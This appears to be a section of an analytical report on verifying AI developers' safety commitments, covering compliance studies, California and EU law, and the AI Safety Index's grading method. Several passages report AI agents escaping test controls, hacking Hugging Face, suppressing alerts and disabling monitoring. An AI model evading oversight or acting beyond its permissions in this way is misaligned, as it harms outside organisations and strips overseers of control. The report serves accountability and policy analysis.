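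The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices were already closer to the commitments. Six of the seven early signatories also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and these six have the highest scores in the study, averaging 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the September average. One company is limited evidence, but the type of company probably explains more of the gap than the signing date does.

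### When a zero means only silence

A zero in this study can mean that a company did nothing, that it acted but published nothing, or that the researchers missed a document. Suppose company A has done 24 of the 30 things and published evidence for half of them, while company B has done 15 and published evidence for all 15. A scores 40% and B scores 50%, although A did more.

A zero is stronger evidence of inaction when a company that had acted would probably have told the public. Imagine 200 companies, half of which pay rewards to outsiders who report flaws. A secret reward attracts no reports, so perhaps 95 of those 100 companies advertise theirs. An analyst then finds nothing for 105 companies, of which only five, about 5%, offer rewards. Suppose also that half of the 200 have a programme to detect insider threats, but only 30 of those 100 mention it in public. The analyst finds nothing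 for 170 companies, of which 70, or 41%, have a programme. These numbers are invented, but they show why a zero is good evidence of inaction on rewards and weak evidence of inaction on insider threats. In the study, both zeros lower a company's score by the same amount.

Wang and colleagues grant that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, and that secrecy about security can be legitimate. They still consider it fair to judge companies on what they disclose, because the companies made these promises in public, to a government, and have said they support transparency. They add that every security indicator was met by at least one company, which suggests that others could reveal more without helping thieves. They want future commitments to come with a public report on implementation, for example after six months.

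The reply is a good defence of the study as a measure of accountability, but a score of zero still isn't evidence of a broken promise. The 53.3% is best read as the share of promised actions that an outsider could confirm from the companies' own documents.

A score of 1 can also mislead. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even if the company also did things that undermined the commitment. Meta, for instance, earned the point on protecting children for its partnerships with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms keeps some abuse from being detected. The study was also a snapshot of 2024, and companies have published a great deal since.

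### What companies reported about themselves

Analysts can fill some of the gaps by asking the companies. In July 2024, MIT Technology Review wrote to the seven original signatories for *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), and all but Inflection described their work. Some replies named outside partners, which makes the claims easier to check. Anthropic, for example, said it had tested Claude 3.5 with the British government's AI Safety Institute before release and had let METR begin exploring the model's ability to act autonomously. The magazine rated progress on testing as good but wanted more work on sharing information.

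Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, who reviewed the replies and later co-wrote the study of the sixteen companies, said it was unclear whether the companies would have taken these measures anyway. The replies could not settle this, because a company can list what it has done since signing, but even honest managers may not know what they would have done if they had not signed. Red-teaming also helps to sell a model, because customers dislike products that misbehave.

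Plans and budgets from before July 2023 would be better evidence. Analysts could also compare the change in signatories' conduct with the change at similar companies that didn't sign. If testing rose by 30% among signatories and by 25% among the others, signing would explain at most a small part of the increase. This comparison would still be imperfect, because companies that were already planning to do more may have been more likely to sign.

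Bommasani also wanted evidence that the measures worked. Several companies said they had worked with Thorn, a child safety non-profit, but he wanted to know how their interventions had reduced the risk to children.

### Disputed breaches

A missed date is the easiest breach to prove. Under the Seoul commitments, companies had until the French summit in February 2025 to publish safety frameworks setting out their thresholds for intolerable risk. That month xAI published a draft that, according to Gallagher, consisted largely of placeholders, and it published a more complete version in August. A draft made up largely of placeholders can't set out those thresholds, so it is fair to call xAI six months late. Other disputes are harder to settle because the two sides disagree about what a word means or about a fact that only the company knows.

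Google promises in its safety framework to run evaluations when a model update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project, the watchdog group for which Gallagher writes, asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later said that Google had run additional tests and found no reason to hold back the release. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro seven days after Deep Think, with separate safety documentation, and Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on that model.

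Google and its critics argued about which model was running, but the clause depends on performance. A score that more than doubled is hard to describe as immaterial, whichever model produced it. However, the quoted clause commits Google to evaluations and does not mention publishing them. If Google ran the additional tests before the launch, it may have kept its promise without giving outsiders any way to know.

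The dispute over whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed safeguards against misalignment was also a legal one. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* said the company was treating the model as "High" in cybersecurity and "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI argued that safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research were needed only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods.

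Even if OpenAI was right about the wording, it still had to show that the model lacked this autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified the ambiguous rule before the release. That argument is strong, because a company interpreting its own rule on launch day has an obvious interest in a reading that allows the launch.

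The stakes were higher in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI promises in its framework to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that several experts thought the models had reached that level. OpenAI did not directly say whether they had. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. In August it restricted Astra because of preliminary evidence of critical cyber capabilities, so the experts' concern was reasonable.

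A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought that on a plain reading the models had reached that level, but he conceded that the flaws they used might not have been severe enough. That concession affects only the first test. The second depends on whether Hugging Face was well defended and whether the attack was new.

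The two sides could also disagree about when a halt should end. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said OpenAI had to implement the safeguards before continuing. The sentence Nolan quotes requires OpenAI only to have "specified" them, which it could do by writing a document.

The attack also weakened OpenAI's defence from February, at least for its newer models. These models had reportedly worked independently for days, so OpenAI could no longer argue that they lacked long-range autonomy. But their behaviour in July is not evidence that OpenAI had misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex, which is a different model.

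### What California's law adds

SB 53 has made it illegal since January 2026 for a large frontier developer to break its own framework. The law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or have begun to, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the text. Three of its provisions, as they appear in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, are especially useful to outsiders:

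- **Changes.** The company must publish any material change to its framework within 30 days and justify it. A silent change from "would" to "may", like those xAI made in 2025, could now be a violation.
- **Releases.** By the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, the company must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part.
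- **Statements.** The company must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework.

The company still has a good deal of discretion. It explains in its own framework how it decides whether a model is "substantially modified", the kind of question at issue over Deep Think. The ban on misleading statements exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. This exemption might protect OpenAI's statement that it complied with the law in February, but it doesn't cover the separate duty to follow the framework.

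Only California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million late in the drafting, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Another Assembly analysis shows that an earlier draft would also have required annual outside audits from 2030. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, predicted that audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

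From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to have an independent auditor check each year whether they follow their safety frameworks, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). The developers will publish a redacted summary of the audit report and give the full report to the state.

California's government also receives information that analysts can't get. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These reports are exempt from public records requests, and from 2027 the office will publish only anonymised totals for incidents.

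The legal definition of an incident is also narrow. Most of its parts require death, injury or a catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack seems to fit only the part about models that deceive their developer to defeat its controls, and that part applies only if the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, both under older law. One is for public nuisance, and the other is under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and carries penalties of $2,500 per violation. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state argues that OpenAI assured the public it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored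 or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Under this approach, a reassuring statement may have legal consequences even if it appears in no safety framework.

OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major developer has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, as quoted in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

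### What European law adds

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act, so an analyst shouldn't treat a missing signature as an exemption.

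Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for a single violation.

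The office sent its first formal requests for information within the month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). Some questions concerned security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. A company can be fined for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, and the office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient. The Commission has not named the companies that received the requests, so outsiders can't yet compare the companies' answers with their public promises.

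By October the EU was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so the answer could determine whether European regulators can enforce companies' promises about how they handle models before launch.

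### One document for the law and another for the public

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write weaker rules. Anthropic's separate, thinner framework for California is the main example. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with it, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to follow. The Illinois audits could have the same weakness, since they will also measure compliance with a text the company writes.

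There is a reasonable case for keeping the legal text separate from the voluntary policy, because a company can then announce goals it isn't sure of meeting. If every ambitious sentence could cost $1 million, a careful lawyer would delete most of them, and the public would lose the detailed policy.

The voluntary document may still be partly covered by the law. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in, so a company that claimed to follow its voluntary policy while knowingly ignoring it could be breaking the law. The law also defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. Many voluntary policies seem to fit that definition, so a court might have to decide whether a company can choose which of its documents counts as its framework.

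### An evidence ladder

Evidence that a company kept a promise ranges from its own statements to an inspection of its systems. Evidence closer to an inspection requires less trust in the company but more time and access.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Company statement | What the company promised or claimed, and when | Whether the claim is true |
| Company's legal filing or formal answer to a regulator | That the company made the claim despite penalties for lying | Anything the wording omits or leaves vague |
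| Outside test | How a particular model or safeguard performed under the test conditions | What the company does with other models and at other times |
| Inspection | Whether records and systems match the claim for the period inspected | Anything the inspectors could not see |

OpenAI's statement that it monitors every internal deployment in which a frontier model uses tools shows how the steps differ. By itself, the statement gives outsiders a claim to check. OpenAI would risk a fine if it repeated a false claim in answer to a formal request from the AI Office. Outside testers could have an agent misbehave on purpose and time how long the alarm took, which would show whether the monitor worked in that deployment. Confirming that OpenAI monitors every such deployment would take an inspection, in which someone compares a full list of deployments with the monitoring records.

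A company's statements are usually more credible when they embarrass it than when they flatter it. OpenAI itself supplied California's figure of more than 80 occasions on which the company lost control of its agents. In October, according to the Associated Press report, OpenAI also disclosed that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. One such admission can disprove a claim that monitoring always works, which even a hundred successful tests could not prove.

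A complaint against a company contains an opponent's allegations, so it is a different kind of evidence from the company's own filing. A lawsuit is valuable partly because it can lead to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, Myrow (2026) reports that Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, expects discovery could produce a fuller account of the Hugging Face attack. Myrow cautions that this depends on the case not settling before trial. In the complaint, California dismisses OpenAI's earlier answers as "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the state several times.

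Employees can help inspectors decide which records to request, though an anonymous report proves little until someone confirms it. The AI Office runs an anonymous inbox for people with inside knowledge of a developer and can ask them follow-up questions without learning who they are (Help Net Security, 2026, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*). Such tips are valuable because inspectors are scarce. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so it will have to judge most promises from documents.

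## Can numbers and policies be combined into a single score?

An assessor who has a compute share, a policy score and a record of conduct for each developer can always combine them into a single composite score by putting the measures on one scale, weighting them and adding them up. But two assessors with the same facts can rank the same developers in opposite orders if they choose different scales or weights.

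### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* about twice a year. In the fourth edition (July 2026), seven experts grade nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral AI of France, and the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The edition has 37 indicators, grouped into six domains.

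| Domain | Indicators | What the reviewers consider |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing, rewards for reporting flaws |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, watermarks, privacy, incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
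| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure and protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published specifications, voluntary commitments, incident reports, lobbying |

The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. They gave the results to the reviewers, who include Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Robert Trager of Oxford. Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade in each domain that matched the reviewer's expertise. The institute turned the letters into numbers on the American grade-point scale, on which an A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3 and so on down to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

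In the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), eight reviewers graded eight companies on 35 indicators. The table gives the overall scores from both editions and the domain grades from July 2026.

| Company | Dec 2025 | July 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
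| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
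| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

A company seems to receive a letter only if its score reaches that letter's full value. A C+ is worth 2.3, so OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C when its score slipped from 2.31 to 2.28. (Elsewhere in the document, the institute still calls 2.28 a C+.) If four reviewers graded each domain, and one of them marked OpenAI down by one 0.3 step in one domain, its overall score would fall by 0.3 ÷ 24, or 0.0125. Three such changes would more than account for the drop. Between the editions, two reviewers also left the panel, one joined, and the institute added two indicators, on incidents and military use. The lower letter is therefore very weak evidence that OpenAI became less careful.

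### How reviewers turn numbers and policies into a grade

None of the index's 37 indicators measures a share of compute or the length of a delay, so the index doesn't score quantified commitments like those of November 2026 separately. Most of its numbers are benchmark results, which describe a model's behavior in tests rather than its developer's promises.

Numbers matter most in the current harms domain, where four of the nine indicators are benchmark results and the other five are described mainly in words. Models score from 0 to 1 on HELM Safety, a set of five tests from Stanford University, where higher is better, but lower is better on a set of tests from the Center for AI Safety. The reviewers see these scores beside accounts of whether the company watermarks its output, trains on users' conversations, faces lawsuits over deaths or sells to armed forces. They have no formula for combining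 the scores with the accounts, so each reviewer decides whether the evidence as a whole looks more like a C ("occasional moderate failures") or a D ("frequent safety failures").

A comparison of Google DeepMind and xAI shows how much the worded evidence can count.

| Evidence on current harms | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (higher is better) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| HELM AIR-Bench (higher is better) | 0.77 | 0.77 |
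| TrustLLM (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Center for AI Safety tests (lower is better) | 57.7 | 47.1 |
| Watermarks | Text and images | None found |
| Grade | C | F |

xAI equalled Google DeepMind on three benchmarks and beat it on the fourth, yet it failed the domain. The reviewers criticised it for reports that its Grok model had mass-produced child sexual abuse material and that people had used it to create fake nude images, including of minors. It is reasonable to count real harm more heavily than a test score. But the reviewers also cited lawsuits over deaths and self-harm allegedly linked to chatbots against Google DeepMind, and they had no common scale for comparing those harms with xAI's. Alibaba Cloud had the best HELM Safety score of all, 0.98, and received a C-.

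Even the benchmark figures depend on someone's judgement. Google's model scored 0.00 on the social bias test, one of the five HELM tests. Its average of 0.87 leaves that test out. Including it would lower the average to 0.70, well below DeepSeek's 0.80. The bias test accepts only exact matches, so a model that answers correctly in the wrong format could get zero. If that happened here, leaving the test out was sensible, but a reader who sees only the average can't tell that it was left out.

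In the safety frameworks domain, the reviewers compare numerical definitions of harm with worded ones. In its legal compliance framework, Anthropic counts a risk as systemic if it could cause more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage, which is similar to the definition of catastrophic risk in California's law. xAI has thresholds for expected deaths and economic damage. Google DeepMind refers to "severe harm" without a figure, but it received a C, while xAI received a D. The reviewers' reason was that xAI gives nobody clear authority to act when a model crosses a threshold, which makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding". They were right not to award points for numbers that don't affect decisions.

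The institute still wants more numbers. In both editions it advised Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and in July it asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable. If the companies did so, outsiders could spot a breach more easily. But the grading would be no more mechanical, because reviewers would still have to judge whether each number was low enough and whether anyone had to act on it.

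An average can also hide a large change within a domain. Anthropic's average grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- between the two editions, although the company had dropped its pledge to pause in the meantime. One reviewer wrote that this retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board", while others praised the framework's detailed definitions and its provision for outside reviews.

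### Companies that do not answer

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the 2026 survey, and the other four companies did not. If a company doesn't answer, the institute grades it on public evidence alone. Answering the survey is also one of the ten indicators of information sharing, so not answering can lower a company's grade in two ways. The company does worse on that indicator, and the reviewers never learn about good practices it has kept private. Google DeepMind and Meta, for example, used the survey to share unpublished details of their whistleblowing policies.

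xAI answered in 2025 but not in 2026, and its grade for information sharing fell from C to D. Meta did the reverse, and its grade rose from D- to D+. The survey can't explain all of either change, since the companies' other disclosures changed too, but the direction is what one would expect.

Reviewers also disagreed about what missing evidence means. Some found "not much to evaluate" on whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there. All three companies received an F for governance, which looks the same as an F for proven misconduct.

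Statisticians have studied this problem in other fields. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, distinguishes data that are missing by chance from data that are missing because of what they would reveal. Rich households, for example, are less likely to report their income. An AI developer may similarly leave a question blank because its protection for whistleblowers is weak, but it may also do so because its lawyers are cautious, and no statistical test can establish which kind of gap it is.

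Suppose a company scores 70 on each of two measures and gives no answer on a third. Its average is 70 if the assessor leaves out the blank and 47 if the assessor counts it as zero. Publishing both figures would show readers how much of the grade depends on the missing answer.

### Common scale, weights and aggregation

The handbook is about comparing countries, but its methods work equally well for companies. It sets out ten steps for building a composite score, from defining the concept to presenting the results. To combine the measures, one step puts them on a common scale and another weights and aggregates them.

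**Common scale.** A percentage, a headcount and a policy score have different units, so an assessor has to convert them before adding them up. One method is to choose a target that earns full marks and score everyone by how close they come to it. Another is to use only the order of the developers, which discards the size of the gaps between them. A third, called min-max, gives 0 to the lowest developer and 1 to the highest:

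score = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

Under min-max, a developer's score depends on who else is in the comparison, and one extreme figure can squeeze all the others together.

The assessor then decides how much weight to give each measure. The OECD describes weights as essentially value judgements, whichever method produces them. This includes equal weights, which may hide the lack of a good reason for choosing any particular weights. To combine Anthropic's six-week delay and OpenAI's two principles into one score, for instance, an assessor would have to decide how much a week of delay counts relative to a principle.

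Equal weights at one level can also produce unequal weights at another. In the AI Safety Index, each domain counts for 1/6 of the total. If reviewers weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, each of the four existential safety indicators would count for 1/24 of the total, and each of the ten information sharing indicators would count for 1/60. The institute lets reviewers choose their own weights within a domain, so the actual weights are unknown and probably differ between reviewers.

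Related indicators can count the same thing twice. In the index, signing the Seoul commitments is an indicator of information sharing. The main promise in those commitments was to publish a safety framework, and safety frameworks have their own domain. A company that signs and then publishes can therefore raise its score in both domains, which is reasonable only if making a promise and keeping it deserve separate credit.

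The usual way to combine scores is a weighted average, in which a high score on one measure makes up for a low score on another at a fixed rate. With equal weights, a company that scores 90 and 10 gets the same 50 as one that scores 50 and 50. A geometric mean multiplies the scores, so a low score reduces the result more. For two measures with equal weights, it is the square root of their product, which gives the first company 30 and the second 50.

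The assessor first has to decide what the composite score should measure. The OECD says composite indices too often mix inputs with outputs. For example, an innovation index might add research spending to the number of new products, although only the products are evidence of how well a country innovates. An AI index that added the share of compute used for safety to the number of serious incidents avoided would have the same fault.

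### The same facts in opposite orders

Two invented developers show how much the choices can matter. Developer A gives 8% of its compute to safety, and its policy scores 40 out of 100. Developer B gives 2%, and its policy scores 70.

Suppose an assessor gives full marks for committing 10% of compute. A then scores 80 for compute and B scores 20. If compute and policies count equally, A's total is (80 + 40) / 2 = 60 and B's is (20 + 70) / 2 = 45. If compute counts for a quarter of the total, A falls to 50 and B rises to 57.5.

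Another assessor keeps the equal weights but requires a third of compute for full marks, borrowing the fraction Bengio, Hinton and others proposed for research budgets. A then gets 24 for compute and B gets 6.

| Compute share for full marks | Weight on compute | A's total | B's total | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | One half | 60 | 45 | A |
| 10% | One quarter | 50 | 57.5 | B |
| One third | One half | 32 | 38 | B |

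The lead can change without either developer changing its compute or its policy. If full marks require 10% of compute, A leads whenever compute has more than a third of the weight. If they require one third of compute, A leads only when compute has more than 62.5% of the weight. With equal weights, the two developers tie when full marks require 20% of compute. An assessor who preferred A could therefore choose any target below 20%, one who preferred B could choose any target above it, and both could defend their choice in public without saying anything false.

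With a geometric mean, the choice of target doesn't affect the order unless a developer exceeds the target. Changing the target multiplies both compute scores by the same amount, so A's remains four times B's. B's policy score is 1.75 times A's, so A leads under either target if the weights are equal, but B leads if compute has less than about 29% of the weight. A geometric mean also harshly penalizes a developer that publishes no compute figure and receives a zero for it, because its total is then zero however good its policy is.

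Min-max has a different weakness, which is that adding a developer can change how the others rank. With only A and B in the comparison, each scores 1 on one measure and 0 on the other, so with equal weights they tie at 50 out of 100. If developer C is added, giving 20% of its compute and scoring 10 on policy, A's total falls to about 42 while B's stays at 50. The Future of Life Institute avoids this problem by asking its reviewers to grade against absolute standards rather than rank the companies.

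### Why sustainability ratings disagree

Investors have used composite scores for companies for decades. Ratings agencies grade thousands of firms on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters, and the grades often conflict. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared the ratings that six agencies gave to the same 924 firms in 2014. The correlation between two agencies' ratings, which would be 1 if they agreed perfectly and 0 if they were unrelated, ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99.

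To find out why, they sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as labour practices and lobbying. They then estimated how much weight each agency gave to each category and split the disagreement into three parts:

- **Measurement, 56%.** Agencies assess the same thing with different indicators. One might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases.
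- **Scope, 38%.** Agencies include different things. One might consider lobbying while another ignores it.
- **Weight, 6%.** Agencies differ on how much each category matters.

They also found a halo effect, in which a firm that scored well in one of an agency's categories tended to score well in that agency's other categories. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after accounting for the firm and category being rated.

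Several of these findings probably apply to AI. Credit agencies agree because they all estimate the same clearly defined thing, the chance that a borrower will default. Neither sustainability nor AI safety is defined that clearly, and companies in both fields have largely been able to choose what they disclose. Raters of AI developers are also likely to disagree because they measure the same thing in different ways. If one rater judged outside testing by the number of testers and another by how long they had access, a developer that gave one firm three months of access would score poorly with the first and well with the second.

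The two assessments differ in scope too, because SaferAI scores only safety frameworks, while the Future of Life Institute also considers lobbying, privacy and military contracts. Their agreement on frameworks is weaker evidence than it seems, since the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. A reviewer who admires a company may grade it in several domains of the institute's AI Safety Index, so a halo effect is possible. Outsiders can't check for one because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

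The small share for weights is the finding most likely to mislead, because it measures how much six agencies actually disagreed about weights across hundreds of firms, not how much weights could matter for a particular pair. A and B are compared on only two measures and have opposite strengths, so a modest change in the weights reverses their order. The same change would usually matter less in an index with dozens of measures, many of which rise and fall together.

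The method doesn't transfer well either. Nine companies are too few to estimate weights for 37 indicators statistically, and the correlation between two ratings of AI developers could change a lot if one company were added or removed. But AI developers are more alike than the banks, mines and retailers in a sustainability index, which should make it easier to agree on what to measure.

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose making all sustainability raters use the same method. They argue that this would fix an imperfect measure in place, invite firms to manipulate it and discourage research into better ones. The earlier study points instead to the benefits of common disclosure rules and a shared list of categories. The same approach would suit AI. A regulator could make every developer report its safety compute with the same denominator and the same definition of safety work, and let each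 rater decide how much that figure should count.

### Alternatives to a single grade

The simplest alternative is to publish the measures side by side. A's profile would be 8% of compute and a policy score of 40, and B's would be 2% and 70. Readers can then decide which measure they care about more. The OECD gives an example of how a total can hide differences. Finland scored 74 and Japan 70 on an index of countries' technological achievement, but Finland scored 19 for patents and 86 for internet use, while Japan scored 100 and 21. The OECD suggests showing such differences with charts and colour codes. The six domain grades in the AI Safety Index already work as a profile if people read past the overall grade.

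Unlike a profile, a set of minimum requirements specifies what is unacceptable. Each developer has to reach the minimum on every measure, and a surplus on one can't make up for a shortfall on another. This suits safeguards that nobody would want to trade away. For instance, if a dangerous model's weights are easy to steal, a large budget for alignment research doesn't fix that.

If the minimum were a D in every domain of the AI Safety Index, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would pass. If it were a C-, no developer would pass, because the highest grade for existential safety is a D+. The weakness of this method is that someone has to choose the minimum, and a small change to it can determine whether any developer passes. Developers also get no credit for exceeding the minimum.

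An assessor can rank developers without choosing weights by placing one above another only if the first is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. This rule doesn't order A and B, since each is better at something. The July 2026 domain grades suggest that it can still order most pairs of real developers. Among nine companies, it orders 31 of the 36 pairs. The exceptions are Meta against Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and xAI against Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each rank above all six of the others, whatever the weights.

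This makes the index's broad ranking much less arbitrary than the example of A and B might suggest. Part of the agreement between domains could still be a halo effect, and the letters hide small differences. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a C+ in risk assessment, but the institute reports that OpenAI leads there, so with exact scores Anthropic would no longer be at least as good as OpenAI in every domain. The letters and overall scores also conflict for one pair of companies. Alibaba Cloud's grade equals or beats Z.ai's in all six domains, but Z.ai has the higher overall score, 0.88 to 0.87. Rounding can produce this result, which is a good reason to ignore a gap of 0.01.

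The remaining alternative is to keep the composite but calculate it with many different weights. The OECD describes drawing random weights 10,000 times to see how much a result changes, and recommends publishing each country's rank with a range. For A and B, if every weight on compute from 0 to 100% is equally likely, A leads in 67% of cases when 10% of compute earns full marks, but in only 37.5% when full marks require one third. Reporting both figures would show how unsettled the comparison is.

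The same approach shows how much the weights in the AI Safety Index would have to change to alter the rankings. If the other five domains share the remaining weight equally, the published letter grades would put Alibaba Cloud ahead of Meta only if current harms counted for more than about 39% of the total, compared with 17% now. A smaller change would eliminate Z.ai's lead over xAI, which would disappear if current harms counted for less than about 11%. These figures are rough because the letter grades are rounded, but they are more informative than a list of ranks from 1 to 9.

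### Who a single grade is for

The main argument for a single grade is that people will use it. Few voters or journalists will read 37 indicators for nine companies, but anyone can understand a C+ and ask why nobody did better. Ratings can also put pressure on companies. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute recommended that Meta complete its survey, and Meta did so for the next edition. That doesn't prove the index caused the change, and answering a survey is among the easiest ways for a company to improve its grade. Berg and colleagues similarly worry that a chief executive might meet a sustainability rater's target without achieving its purpose.

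Opponents of a single score object mainly to the weights. The economist Andrew Sharpe, quoted by the OECD, described a long dispute between "aggregators", who believe that a single summary figure can be meaningful and attracts attention, and "non-aggregators", who would stop at a good set of separate indicators because they consider the weighting arbitrary. A single grade also makes it harder to see what a company should fix. Anthropic's C+ combines a B+ for sharing information with a D+ for existential safety, which the reviewers consider the more serious issue for the whole industry.

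The objection is decisive against using a composite for close comparisons, such as whether OpenAI deserved a C or a C+, or whether one company is slightly safer than another. It is much weaker against conclusions that hold under any weights. Readers can see that three companies are well ahead of the other six, or that no company earned more than a D+ for existential safety, without deciding how much privacy matters relative to whistleblowing. The press can safely report such findings from an index. The institute could help with closer comparisons by publishing each domain's score to two decimal places, so that readers could apply their own weights and see whether the order changes.

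## Which developer is making the greater effort?

Relative effort is how much a developer gives up for safety compared with others, allowing for its size, starting point and competitive position. "Effort" can mean at least four things here:

- the resources a developer spends on safety, in chips, money or staff time
- the share of its capacity that this spending represents
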